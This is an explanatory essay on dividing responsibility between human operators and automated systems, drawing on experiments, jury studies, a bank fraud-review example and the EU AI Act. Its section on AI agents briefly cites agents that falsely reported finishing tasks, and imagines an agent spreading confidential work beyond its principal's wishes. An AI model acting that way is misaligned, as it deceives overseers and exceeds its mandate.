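A low share is a good reason to look beyond the operator. With the better alert system, the alerts account for 88% of the uncertainty about which payments the bank blocks. The people who chose that system, set its threshold and monitored its performance therefore had a large influence on what the bank did, and a board that interviewed only the reviewer would miss most of that influence. Looking further also helps the board avoid making the reviewer a moral crumple zone. But neither the 88% nor the reviewer's 12% measures guilt, so the board has to examine those people's duties, control and knowledge as it does the reviewer's.

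Two reviewers using this system could each release a fraudulent transaction and have the same 12% causal share, even if one had six seconds to decide and no way to reach the customer, while the other had an hour and ignored the customer's call reporting the theft. In both cases the board should ask why the bank arranged the work as it did, but it has good grounds to blame the reviewer only in the second.

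## Compare with how observers and juries assign responsibility

The reviewer's managers, the customer and perhaps a jury will also judge how responsible she is, probably without calculating her share. Researchers have compared people's judgements with the calculated shares, and have used fictional accidents to find out what makes people assign more or less responsibility. People who disagree with a calculation may be biased, or they may have noticed something it leaves out.

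### Predicted, measured and felt responsibility

In a 2019 paper, Douer and Meyer tested the average causal share on students at Tel Aviv University who acted as factory inspectors. On each trial, a participant saw a rectangle and accepted or rejected the item it represented. The 40% of items that were defective had taller rectangles on average, but the heights overlapped. A red or green square showed what an automated system had concluded. Participants gained a point for a correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one. They did 50 practice trials with each system and then 50 that counted.

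The first experiment had 60 participants. Half saw rectangles that were hard to tell apart (a sensitivity of 1), and half saw easier ones (2.3). Everyone worked with a weak system (sensitivity 1) and a strong one (2.3). The second experiment gave 30 participants the hard rectangles and two strong systems, one of which had a very low threshold for signalling a defect. After using each system, participants rated how much they had relied on it and how much it had contributed. Douer and Meyer turned the answers into a score from 1 to 7 for how responsible each participant felt.

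| Experiment | Inspector | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Poor | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| First | Poor | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| First | Good | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| First | Good | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |
| Second | Poor | Strong | 12% | 43% | 2.3 |
| Second | Poor | Strong, very low threshold | 73% | 85% | 4.2 |

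Across these six rows, the correlation between the predicted and measured shares is 0.98, which is good evidence that the model predicts which conditions lead people to take a larger share. The correlation does not show whether the model predicts the size of the share, because adding 20 points to every measured share would leave the correlation unchanged. The measured shares average 66%, and the predicted ones average 50%.

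The system in the last row had a very low threshold. It flagged nearly every defective item but also 65% of the good ones, so a red square was right only about half the time. The model's less obvious prediction is that even a poor inspector should then take a large share of the responsibility, and participants did. Their share exceeded the predicted 73%, mainly because they distrusted the green squares, although these were right 99% of the time.

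The largest gaps appear where a poor inspector worked with a strong system of the ordinary kind. According to Douer and Meyer, these participants overestimated their own ability and lost points as a result. That looks like a bias, because nothing about the task made their extra interventions useful. But the setting may have encouraged it. Participants had to learn how good each system was from a short practice, and the researchers had told them to compare two systems the factory might buy. Someone with those instructions may be reluctant just to copy the square.

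A review board should consider these gaps when it compares a reviewer's measured share with the theoretical one. If a reviewer who is poor at the task takes a 45% share with an excellent alert system, she is using the system badly, but the average student in the same position did too. Better feedback would therefore be a more sensible response than discipline.

Felt responsibility rose and fell with the measured share, with a correlation of 0.94. Douer and Meyer conclude that participants judged their own contributions quite accurately, partly because the felt and measured figures in the second experiment were identical after normalisation. But this match adds little evidence, because the experiment compared only two systems, and the usual ways of normalising make any two pairs of averages identical if they fall in the same order.

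Further analysis suggested that how responsible participants felt depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had actually contributed. An operator who admires a system may therefore feel that she had little to do with its results even if she often overrules it. An investigator should not rely on her own account, whether she claims a lot of responsibility or a little.

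Participants also rated whether "a human remains responsible for the classification process" when using each system. In the first experiment, poor inspectors rated this 4.3 on average for the strong system, but rated their own contribution only 2.5. The two questions differ too much to show that people judge others more harshly than themselves. The answers are consistent if participants took the question about a human remaining responsible to mean role responsibility, since an inspector can have the job of making decisions while contributing little to them.

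### Watching someone else work

*Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) reports a later experiment with 30 pairs of students. In each pair, one student did the inspection task with the hard rectangles while the other sat behind and watched. The operator's measured share of responsibility was 81% with the weak system and 49% with the strong one, compared with predictions of 69% and 12%.

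| Rating of the inspector's responsibility (1 to 7) | Weak system | Strong system | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the inspector | 4.5 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| By the observer | 4.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |

Observers made less allowance for the quality of the system than the inspectors did. They gave the inspectors slightly less responsibility than the inspectors gave themselves with the weak system, and more with the strong one, but did not rate them as more responsible overall. Observers also thought the inspectors had relied on the strong system only a little more than on the weak one, whereas the inspectors reported relying on it much more.

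Douer and Meyer warn that managers may for this reason blame operators who were right to trust a good system. The warning is reasonable, but the experiment does not show that the observers were less accurate than the inspectors. If the seven-point scale is converted to run from 0% to 100%, the observers' rating for the strong system becomes 35% and the inspectors' own becomes 25%. The measured share was 49%, so the observers came closer. This conversion is rough, since nobody told participants that a 4 meant 50%. Still, the inspectors interfered with the strong system far more than they should have, and the observers may have noticed.

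The inspectors were also biased, rating the system as worse than themselves when it was exactly as weak as they were. Observers who saw the weak system before the strong one rated it, if anything, as slightly better than the inspector. A reviewer who says after a loss that the alerts were useless may sincerely believe it even if it is wrong, so the board should check the alerts' record.

### The dairy's staff

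The calculated share of responsibility and people's judgements conflict most sharply in the case of the Israeli dairy, where the operator's calculated share was zero. Douer and colleagues described three incidents to five staff members and asked them to rate the operator's responsibility for the loss from 0% to 100%.

In the first incident, the operator obeyed an alert that a container was empty. It was full, and the dairy lost milk worth 10,000 shekels. The shift supervisor had filled the container half an hour earlier but was busy elsewhere. The control-room operator who took part in the study thought his fictional colleague had acted sensibly and bore little responsibility. The study's shift supervisor held the operator fully responsible, because he could have called the supervisor and asked. The finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker gave similar ratings.

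The calculation doesn't address the supervisor's reason, because it considered only two actions, complying and going to look. A phone call might have been an inexpensive third option. But the dairy's 30 containers produce about 144 true alerts a day and one false alert a month, so an operator who called about every alert would make nearly 4,000 calls to catch one error. At the factory's average loss of 5,040 shekels, each call would save about 1.3 shekels on average. Calling made sense only if the operator had a particular reason to doubt this alert, and the description of the incident includes no such reason. The staff seem to have judged him by what they learned afterwards.

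The milk would have survived if the operator had checked, so his degree of responsibility under Chockler and Halpern's counterfactual formula is 1. His degree of blame, which depends on how likely the loss looked, is about 1 in 4,000. Four of the five staff gave a rating that fits the degree of responsibility, and the participating operator's rating fits the degree of blame.

In the second incident the loss was 2,000 shekels, and the operator remembered filling the container some hours earlier, so the alert seemed plausible. This time the supervisor and both managers held him only partly responsible. They may have done so because he had better reason to trust the alert, which should matter, or because the loss was smaller, which was luck. The two incidents differ in both respects, so we cannot tell from the ratings which explanation is right.

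In the third incident, the operator doubted an alert and went to check it. The alert was correct, and the check delayed production at a cost of 750 shekels. Most of the staff thought he had acted properly, but three of them still held him responsible for the delay. These judgements are compatible, since he caused the delay but may have had a good reason. However, it would be unfair to penalise operators both for obeying a false alert and for checking a true one.

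Douer and colleagues compare the staff's ratings to the fundamental attribution error, the tendency to explain other people's conduct by their character and overlook their circumstances. Five people are too few to establish this tendency, and the researchers call the answers anecdotal. The staff also had interests of their own, since the operator was judging someone in his own job and the supervisor was judging an incident in which a supervisor had been away from the control room. Douer and colleagues add that the earlier laboratory study found the same tendency to hold others more responsible, but the study itself concluded that participants rated another person much as they rated themselves.

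### Having a choice

Authority clearly affects how responsible people feel, but the effect does not grow steadily with the number of choices. In *Don't blame me*, 274 people recruited online supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. They had up to seven seconds to choose among six actions. A simulated AI left all six available to some participants and only four, two or one to others, greying out the rest as unsafe. Participants could also reject all the available actions, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

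Participants left with one action felt less morally responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six, who did not differ significantly from one another. The study's abstract says that judgements of the AI's responsibility stayed the same across the groups, but the results section reports a significant difference between the groups with one action and six. Judgements of the developer's responsibility did not change.

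The average causal share, by contrast, is based on uncertainty and would rise with each option the AI leaves open. Suppose that each of the six actions is chosen equally often overall, and that overseers pick at random from the actions left open. Their share would be 0% with one action, 39% with two, 77% with four and 100% with six. Real participants did not choose at random, so these figures illustrate the pattern but do not estimate their shares.

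The participants' feelings here reflect something the share omits. A person who can choose between a safe action and a dangerous one already has the choice that matters most morally, and four more dangerous actions would add little. The feelings are a less reliable guide to whether anyone could have prevented the harm. Participants gave their ratings after the last emergency, which the researchers had arranged so that every action ended in a crash. Participants who had several actions available felt responsible for a crash that none of those actions would have avoided. A board should therefore not treat an operator's sense of guilt as evidence that she could have done better.

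Observers can make a similar mistake about controls that nobody could use. *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes* (Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues, 2024) found in four experiments that people blame a human more for a machine's error if the human could in theory have taken over, even without the time or ability to do it. *The Illusion of Control* (Dinerstein, 2024) describes the experiments. In one, 136 Norwegians read about a self-driving car, safer than human drivers, that swerved into traffic and badly injured two people. Half of them read that the car also had a manual mode, which the owner had chosen not to use. This half condemned the owner more and held the manufacturer less liable than the other half did, but still thought the manufacturer more liable than the owner. The pattern was similar for a robot surgeon, an AI that read X-rays and an automated investment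 service.

Another experiment, with 454 Americans, investigated why. When the car had a manual mode, participants saw the owner as more of a cause of the accident and found it easier to imagine that he could have prevented it. This also happened when they knew the AI made fewer mistakes than people.

Blaming the owner a little more for choosing the automatic mode would be right if he had known it could not handle the conditions. But in the crash described to the Norwegians, the automatic mode was the safer choice. Unless he had some warning that this trip was different, the extra blame is a bias, because people are comparing the accident with an imagined trip on which he drove perfectly. It is the same mistake as saying the bank's reviewer has control because her screen has a button she has no time to press.

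*Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes that they cannot reasonably avoid* concerns drivers who are supposed to supervise the car. Participants rated the driver's responsibility from 0 to 100, and separately rated how aware she would be and whether she could successfully take control. Separating these questions is a useful precaution for any inquiry, because a person who has to write down whether the driver could have taken over may notice that the answer doesn't support blaming her.

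The case for bias is stronger when the person had no control at all. *Not in Control, but Liable?* reports seven experiments in which 2,668 participants judged people riding in cars that injured a pedestrian. Participants held the owner of a fully automated car, and even a passenger in a driverless taxi, more responsible than a passenger in an ordinary taxi. The owner might have duties such as maintaining the car, which could justify the higher rating, but neither taxi passenger had control or such duties. Perhaps participants wanted to hold a person responsible and, with no driver in the driverless taxi, treated its passenger as a moral crumple zone.

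Some judgements about control are consistent with the calculation. In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, participants held the supervisor more responsible for an AI's wrongdoing when the AI was closely supervised than when it was autonomous. They held everyone else connected with the AI more responsible when it acted autonomously. The average causal share also falls when a reviewer loses authority. In that case, the study's participants seem to have looked to the other people involved, as a review board should.

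### When the person and the machine both err

In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2020), participants read about cars that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver who could step in, and either could be a human or a machine. When only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether human or machine. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more.

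No measure in the earlier sections explains the difference. If the main driver fails to brake and the second driver fails to step in, a correct decision by either would save the pedestrian. Each therefore has a degree of responsibility of 1, regardless of which one is human.

Participants might be justified in blaming the human driver more in some crashes, because a driver can be expected to recognise an unusual danger that the machine was never built to recognise. That depends on the details of each crash, so it does not support a general rule of blaming the human first. A weaker defence is that the human must take all the blame because a machine cannot deserve any. Participants were willing to blame the machine when it alone had erred, and even if a car cannot be blamed, the people who designed it can.

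In the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, Iyad Rahwan, one of the researchers, suggests that the public and perhaps the courts would tend to absolve the technology and its manufacturers, so regulators might have to step in to make automated cars safer.

*Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) found no such preference for blaming humans. In its three studies, people blamed whoever had broken a norm, or standard of proper conduct, and judged humans and machines alike. The difference may arise because participants treated the machines as independent actors, as Meier and colleagues suggest, whereas a car that shares the driving may look more like the driver's tool.

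This attention to norms is a reason to take ordinary judgements seriously, because the average causal share does not reflect norms. If two reviewers have the same 12% share but only one breaks a norm by ignoring a customer's call, an observer who blames her more has noticed a relevant difference that the formula omits.

The third of these studies also found that blaming one party more led people to blame the other less. That is appropriate if the first party's conduct explains or excuses the second's, as when a bank hides the error rates from its reviewer. If both were careless, blaming one less because the other is also to blame is the pie fallacy, which treats responsibility as a fixed total to be divided.

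### An ignored alert in front of a jury

The reviewer in the running case released a payment that the system had flagged. Radiologists are in a similar position when they see nothing wrong on a scan that an AI has marked as abnormal. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment led by the radiology researcher Michael Bernstein on how jurors might judge radiologists. More than 1,300 American adults read about a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer, and said whether they would find the radiologist liable.

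AZmed, a company that sells AI for radiology, gives these results.

| What participants read | Found the radiologist liable, brain bleed | Found the radiologist liable, lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The AI also missed the abnormality | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI detected the abnormality | 72.9% | 78.7% |

These percentages are the shares of participants who would hold the radiologist liable, not shares of the blame. Bernstein concluded that missing something an AI has found could be worse for a radiologist than missing it without AI.

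The difference is at least partly justified, even though the radiologist made the same mistake in each version. An AI's warning gives a radiologist more reason to look again, just as an alert raises the chance that a payment is fraudulent. Whether a warning makes a miss unreasonable depends on how often such warnings are right, which the participants behind the figures in the table did not know.

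Some other participants were told that the AI had detected the brain bleed but that half of its warnings were false. Of these, 48.8% found the radiologist liable, compared with 72.9% of those who weren't told about the false warnings. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* likewise reports that learning the error rates made participants judge the radiologist less harshly.

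Telling jurors the error rate therefore made them more lenient, as it should have, but perhaps too lenient. If half of the AI's warnings are false, a warning still means a 50% chance of bleeding in the brain, which is a strong reason to examine the scan again. Yet participants were about as lenient as when the AI had also missed the bleed. Some may have taken "half are false" to mean that the warnings were worthless. They could also have reasoned, correctly, that a careful radiologist would often have to overrule such a system. But to decide whether this radiologist was careful, they would need to know what the scan looked like to someone who did not yet know whether there was a bleed.

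The bank's two frauds illustrate the danger. On all the reviewer's evidence, the chance of fraud was 8% when she overrode an alert and 11% when she released the payment that had raised no alert. Both releases were reasonable, and overriding the alert was slightly safer. If a jury reacted as the mock jurors did, it would probably judge her more harshly for the override. Telling jurors that 28% of alerts are false would not be enough to correct this, because they would still put the chance of fraud at 72%. They would also need to hear about the call to the customer and how strong that evidence was.

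How the radiologist worked before reaching a conclusion also seems to affect jurors. In a follow-up study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice claims*, 282 participants considered a similar case in which the radiologist's workflow varied. They saw the radiologist as less liable when the radiologist had read the images twice. AJMC (2026) notes that it is unknown whether a second reading would help if the AI had missed the abnormality, and that the study cannot predict the outcomes of real trials.

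If a radiologist's second reading produces no new evidence and ends in the same wrong answer, it changes neither the information share nor the reasonableness score. Jurors who give credit for it are judging the radiologist's diligence, which is relevant to blame, but a second reading done only as a formality could still mislead them.

### Proof and division in court

A rating is not enough in a real court, where the claimant must first prove causation, normally under the but-for test. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) points out that, even before that proof, someone has to decide which of the many people and components contributing to an AI system's behaviour to treat as the cause.

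The ordinary standard of proof is all or nothing. Suppose a customer loses 10,000 dollars because a reviewer carelessly released a payment, but the bank's software might have sent the money even if she had blocked it. If there is a 55% chance that a block would have worked, the customer has proved causation and can recover the full 10,000 dollars. If the chance is 45%, the customer recovers nothing, rather than 4,500 dollars.

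Comparative fault applies later, once the court has found more than one party at fault and has to divide the loss. If a jury assigns 30% of the fault to the reviewer and 70% to the managers who disabled a safety check, their shares of a $10,000 loss are $3,000 and $7,000. If the customer had carelessly given away a password, the jury might also assign the customer a percentage, which would reduce the award. Some places let the claimant collect the whole award from one defendant, while others limit each defendant to its own percentage.

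These percentages must add up to 100 because they divide a single loss. They measure neither the probability that each party caused the harm nor how much of the variation in a system's actions each party explains. A jury can therefore assign 30% of the fault to a reviewer without contradicting an engineer who calculates the reviewer's average causal share as 12%.

A federal jury in Miami divided responsibility this way in August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*. In 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and looked for it with his foot on the accelerator. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it.

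McGee had already settled with the claimants, so the trial concerned Tesla. The claimants argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla blamed McGee alone, pointing out that he had taken his eyes off the road and overridden the car's speed control by pressing the accelerator. The jury found that the car's design was defective and that Tesla had failed to give adequate warnings. It assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee and 33% to Tesla.

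| Award | Total | Tesla's part |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the harm | $129 million | About $43 million (33%) |
| Punitive damages | $200 million | $200 million |
| Both | $329 million | About $243 million (74%) |

Punitive damages are meant to punish and deter, so they do not follow the division of fault. The jury assigned Tesla 33% of the responsibility but ordered it to pay $243 million, about three-quarters of the total award. Readers who saw only the first figure would form a very different view of the company from those who saw only the second. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal.

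The jury assigned some of the blame to the technology and more to McGee, the driver. This resembles the pattern that Awad and colleagues found, in which the human receives more of the blame when both parties err. One verdict cannot confirm the pattern, however, and this jury had good reason to blame McGee more, since he was driving with his eyes off the road and his foot on the accelerator.

None of the measures in the earlier sections would have produced the jury's split of 67% and 33%. On the claimants' account, McGee would have prevented the crash by watching the road, and Tesla would have prevented it by keeping Autopilot off that road, because McGee would then have paid attention. Each would therefore have a degree of responsibility of 1. The average causal share would require records of many drives, and would measure who usually controlled the car, not who behaved badly that evening.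 The jury had to weigh a driver's inattention against a company's design and warnings, and it did not have to explain why it chose 33% instead of 25% or 40%.

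## Choose a design with the operator's responsibility in view

The Miami jury judged Tesla's design after a crash. A designer can ask earlier how much responsibility a product will leave to its user, and Douer and Meyer built their average causal share to answer that question. The table applies their formulas to four ways the bank could arrange its payment reviews.

| Design | Average points per payment | Reviewer's average causal share |
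|---|---|---|
| The alert system decides alone | 7.08 | 0% |
| The reviewer has a veto only | 7.35 | 19% |
| The reviewer has full choice | 7.59 | 42% |
| The reviewer decides alone, without alerts | 5.95 | 100% |

(The last figure is 100% rather than the 91% of a reviewer who ignores her alerts, because here there is no system at all.)

A larger human share improves a design only when it comes from something useful that the person adds. In the first three designs, the points and the share rise together, but the fourth design has the largest share and the worst results. The bank could also raise the share of a reviewer with full choice by buying a worse alert system. Lowering the system's sensitivity from 3 to 1 would raise her share from 12% to 85% and reduce the bank's average from 8.82 points to 6.33.

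The table also leaves out the cost of the reviewer's time. A reviewer with a veto examines only the 193 payments in 1,000 that have alerts, and each examination gains the bank about 1.4 points on average. Full choice requires her to examine the other 807 as well, which gains about 0.3 points each. If an examination costs the bank 0.2 points in wages, full choice is still the best design. At 0.5 points, the veto is better, and full choice is hardly better than having no reviewer.

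### What the designer can change

The next table shows how the share and the points change when the bank alters one feature of the full-choice design. In one row, the bank alters two.

| Change | Reviewer's share | Average points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 7.59 |
| Better evidence raises her sensitivity to 2.0 | 55% | 8.15 |
| She thinks the alerts are much less reliable than they are | 68% | 7.26 |
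| She thinks the alerts are much more reliable than they are | 19% | 7.41 |
| The bank lowers the alert threshold to the midpoint | 46% | 7.56 |
| The bank limits her to a veto | 19% | 7.35 |
| The bank limits her to a veto and lowers the threshold | 38% | 7.50 |
| Lack of time reduces her sensitivity to 1.0 | 20% | 7.19 |

**Independent evidence** raises both the reviewer's share of responsibility and the points. The bank might give her a direct line to customers, or records from the receiving bank that the alert system doesn't have. The improvement in the table is worth paying for if it costs less than 0.56 points per payment. A screen that explains the system's score is cheaper and may help her spot a faulty alert, but it adds no facts about the payment. Douer and Meyer conclude that people have a significant share only when they contribute something the system lacks, such as their own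 sources of information or a better ability to choose actions.

**Disclosing error rates** can move the share in either direction, depending on what the reviewer believed before. In the table, the reviewer who underrates the system thinks 53% of alerts are right, when the true figure is 72%. She overrides too many alerts and blocks too many payments that raised none. The reviewer who overrates the system thinks 87% are right and defers too much. Accurate figures would bring both reviewers' shares back to 42%. The main cost is keeping the figures accurate, because the bank has to investigate random samples of payments and issue new figures when the base rate changes.

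**The system's threshold** should depend on what the operator can do about an alert. If the system decided alone, lowering the threshold to the midpoint would not be worthwhile because it would block too many honest payments. A reviewer with a veto can release many of those payments, but she cannot stop a fraud that raises no alert. When she reviews the alerts, the lower threshold raises the average from 7.35 to 7.50 and doubles her share. However, she would have to examine 295 payments in 1,000 instead of 193, and more of the alerts would be false, which increases the risk of alarm fatigue.

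**A wider power to override** raises the operator's share of responsibility, but it also takes staff time and gives the operator more chances to make things worse. The student inspectors in Tel Aviv took a much larger share with a strong system than they should have, and lost points as a result. Wider authority also becomes less valuable as the system improves. If the alerts had a sensitivity of 3, letting the reviewer block payments that had no alert would gain only about 0.04 points for each one she examined.

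**More time** raises the operator's share if she can use it to learn something. In the table, giving the reviewer time to call customers raises her sensitivity from 1.0 to 1.5. Her share doubles and the bank gains 0.40 points per payment, before subtracting the extra wages and the annoyance of customers whose payments are late. An extra minute spent rereading the same screen would add to wages and delays without the benefit. Douer and Meyer suggest extending their model to include limits on how fast a person can take in information, but for now the designer has to measure how accuracy changes with time and enter the result as a change in sensitivity.

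### When the operator and the designers weigh errors differently

These calculations mostly assume that the reviewer and the people who set the alert threshold agree about how bad each kind of error is, but Douer and Meyer also examined cases of disagreement. In one example, the system is three times as sensitive as the operator, so she should rely on it almost entirely, and her share is below 10%. If her threshold for acting is more than ten times as strict or as lenient as the system's, her share rises to between 40% and 50%. It rises because she relies less on a system whose recommendations no longer match her goals, not because she has become better at the task.

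The effect of differing thresholds on the operator's share of responsibility depends on how sensitive she is compared with the system. When she was three times as sensitive as the system, her share was very high whatever the thresholds. When the system was one and a half times as sensitive as she was, and neither was very good, differing thresholds had a larger effect because weak alerts could not make up for the disagreement.

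A disagreement like this could easily arise at the bank. Suppose the alerts have a sensitivity of 3 and the reviewer has a sensitivity of 1. If she blocks payments when the chance of fraud exceeds 40%, as the bank's points imply she should, her share is about 2% and the bank averages 8.74 points. Now suppose her manager reprimands her whenever an honest customer complains, and she starts to block payments only when the chance exceeds 87%, which raises the odds she requires tenfold. An alert by itself puts the chance just under 87%, so she releases more than a third of the payments with alerts. Her share rises to 35%, and the bank's average falls to 7.44. The bank would have done better without her, but the fault lies mainly with the reprimands.

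Sometimes the operator has the right priorities. A supplier may have set the threshold for a bank with different customers, and a reviewer who discounts the alerts would be correcting for that. The designers and operators should therefore agree on how serious each kind of error is before anyone sets a threshold. This takes little more than some meetings and is likely to be cheaper than a better system.

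### When the operator's ability changes during the shift

A design that suits a rested reviewer may not suit a tired one. Saad and Meyer, whose model allows for such changes in the operator, found that a system needs high sensitivity to influence an operator much. But even an excellent system is unlikely to sway an operator who is very good at the task herself, so the system has a major influence only at particular combinations of human and machine ability.

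As a result, a tired operator can move abruptly from relying on her own judgement to relying on the system. Saad and Meyer call this a "Responsibility Cliff", and a designer would need to check how abrupt the change is in real work. Douer and Meyer's simpler measure shows a smaller version of the problem. If the reviewer's sensitivity fell from 1.5 to 1.0 over a shift and she adjusted to it, her share of the responsibility would roughly halve, although her job description and authority had not changed.

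The bank can measure this by slipping old payments with known outcomes into the queue at different hours. If reviewers become much less accurate after six hours, it could shorten their shifts or send the hardest payments to reviewers who have just started their shift, though either would cost money. A bank that does neither should not expect the same judgement from a reviewer at the end of the day as at the beginning.

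### Choices that exist only for show

Douer and Meyer worry that as systems improve, organisations will keep people in the loop only to satisfy regulators. An operator with nothing to add may lose interest or interfere more than she should, and either would probably make the results worse. If something goes wrong, she may also become a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a failure she had little control over, and she may blame herself.

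Such a job often comes with pseudo-choices, which let the organisation name a human decision-maker without giving her any real influence. Suppose the reviewer can click "Confirm block" or "Refer for further checks" for each payment with an alert, but the bank has nobody to carry out the checks and blocks referred payments after a day. The log would record her name and her choice, although the payment is blocked either way. She could appear to have a large share of the responsibility if an investigator counted the button she clicked as the implemented action, but her share would be zero if the investigator counted what happened to the payment.

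*Don't blame me*, the study of people supervising a simulated drone, takes up an argument by Sarah Sterz and colleagues that oversight based on pseudo-choices is ineffective and should not satisfy legal requirements. Participants could reject every action, but this was probably a pseudo-choice because it could not save the drone. The study suggests that a designer may remove useless options if a meaningful choice remains, since participants with two actions felt as responsible as those with six.

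According to the study, oversight would also be ineffective if the AI left one suitable action and one unsuitable one, but that seems too strong. The bank's reviewer always faces that choice, and her job is to work out which action is suitable. Her choice would be a pretence only if the answer were obvious or she had no way to find it.

Designers can test whether an option is a pretence by trying to describe a realistic case in which an operator would have good reason to choose it, could do so in time, and would change the result by doing so. This is a better test than how often the option is used, because an operator may need an emergency stop once in ten years.

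Participants in the study made better decisions only when the AI left them a single action, and therefore no real choice. If a safe design leaves the human with nothing to decide, it is unclear why the law should require a human there. Douer and Meyer think society will have to choose between removing people from such systems and limiting the systems. But a designer can also move the person to a point where her judgement still matters. The bank's reviewer might do more good by investigating samples of unflagged payments, or by helping to set the threshold, than by confirming alerts that are nearly always right.

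### Agents that never stop to ask

AI agents make this kind of move more urgent, because they may act continuously without presenting separate decisions for anyone to approve. In Baum and colleagues' example, the head of a research group lets a correspondence agent sort her messages, draft replies and accept or decline meetings. She cannot check everything it does without losing the time it saves her.

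Checking a few of the agent's actions could miss harm that may only be visible in the pattern. The agent declines each meeting for a good reason, such as a full calendar or an unfamiliar name. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week most of the refusals fall on students she is supposed to supervise. She might have approved every refusal, but she would object to the pattern if she saw it. Similarly, the agent might forward an unpublished manuscript to six colleagues, with a sensible reason each time, and so spread confidential work far more widely than she would allow.

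The average causal share is of little use here. It doesn't count influence through fixed rules, which are her main form of control, so it would be zero even if she wrote every rule the agent follows.

Baum and colleagues call her documented rules a "normative agenda". It covers four matters, shown here with examples for an autonomous agent that the bank might use to investigate suspicious payments.

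| The rules state | For the bank's agent |
|---|---|
| What the agent is for | Stop fraud without leaving honest customers unable to pay |
| What it may and may not do | It may hold a payment for four hours but may not close an account |
| What it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case | Whether a delay could cause hardship, as with rent or medical bills |
| When it must hand over to a person | When a customer disputes a hold, or when holds on one group of customers double in a day |

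The last example would catch a pattern that isn't visible in any single hold. The person can inspect the results and revise the rules only if the agent's software accepts rules with reasons and exceptions instead of a flat list of prohibitions, keeps records that a person can realistically read, and applies revisions promptly. Baum and colleagues think organisations should postpone high-risk uses of agents that cannot meet these conditions. They cite a test in which some working agents reported finishing a task when the state of the computer showed they had not. The bank should therefore not rely on the agent's own account of its work.

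### Answerable without being at fault

If the agent still causes harm, Baum and colleagues hold that the person who set its rules must answer for it, even if she did nothing wrong. They call this "strict moral answerability", after the legal term for offences that do not require intention or negligence. Answering for the harm means explaining it to the people whose interests the rules were meant to protect. The group's head would owe an explanation to a student who lost her supervision, even if nobody could reconstruct why the agent refused each meeting.

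Her explanation may clear her of blame. She might justify the outcome by showing that the rules were right and the refusals acceptable. She might admit that the rules had a gap but offer an excuse, such as that she could not reasonably have known about it. She could also deny that the agent caused the harm, or that preventing it was part of her role. Blame is appropriate only if she has neither a justification nor an excuse.

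The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that a person cannot be answerable for a harm she had no opportunity to prevent. If the harm was unforeseeable, she had no chance to respond to the reasons against causing it. Maximilian Kiener, who co-wrote the proposal, replies that she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against harms of that type. The group's head could not foresee that the agent would expose one particular draft, but she knew it might expose confidential work, and she wrote rules to prevent this.

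The reply is convincing when the person really controlled the precautions. It would also explain why managers who carefully chose the bank's alert threshold must still answer for the frauds it misses. It is less convincing when an employer dictates the rules and an employee only types them in, because the argument depends on an earlier opportunity that the employee never had.

If the rules were sound but the agent failed to follow them, the company that supplied it is also answerable, and the supplier and the rule-setter can both be fully answerable for the same harm. If the rule-setter wrote careless rules or never inspected the results, she is at fault in the ordinary way.

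Baum and colleagues discuss four difficulties with their proposal.

One objection is that rules and inspection records can create an illusion of control, because an organisation could produce all the right documents without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues reply that their conditions cannot prevent this but do make it easier to recognise. One practical test would be whether an inspection has ever led anyone to change a rule.

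Two people might write equally careful rules, but only one of them meets a case her rules did not anticipate. Baum and colleagues accept that their proposal shifts this moral luck without removing it. Both people are answerable for whatever happens within their roles, but only the unlucky one will have to give an excuse. She can say that she could not have foreseen the case, though observers may blame her anyway.

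The proposal also depends on conditions that adopting it would not guarantee. The rule-setter needs time to read the records and revise the rules, and the people affected need a recognised right to complain and the means to use it. A bank that makes one manager responsible for 20 agents, with an hour a week to inspect them, would violate the spirit of the proposal and probably fail to meet its conditions.

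The proposal's last difficulty is its scope, which may be the most serious problem for the bank. It covers one person supervising one or more agents, but not yet several people sharing the supervision, agents negotiating with one another, or an institution setting the rules as a body. Committees usually set a bank's rules, so the bank would have to name the person who can change each rule before it could decide who must answer for that rule.

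### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Law can reduce the mismatch between an operator's duties and her control by setting requirements for designers. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Where appropriate and proportionate, the design must let overseers understand the system's abilities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system safely.

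These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to postpone them from the general starting date of 2 August 2026, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes credit scoring but makes an exception for detecting financial fraud, so the bank's alerts would probably fall outside Article 14, though a bank could still use it as a guide.

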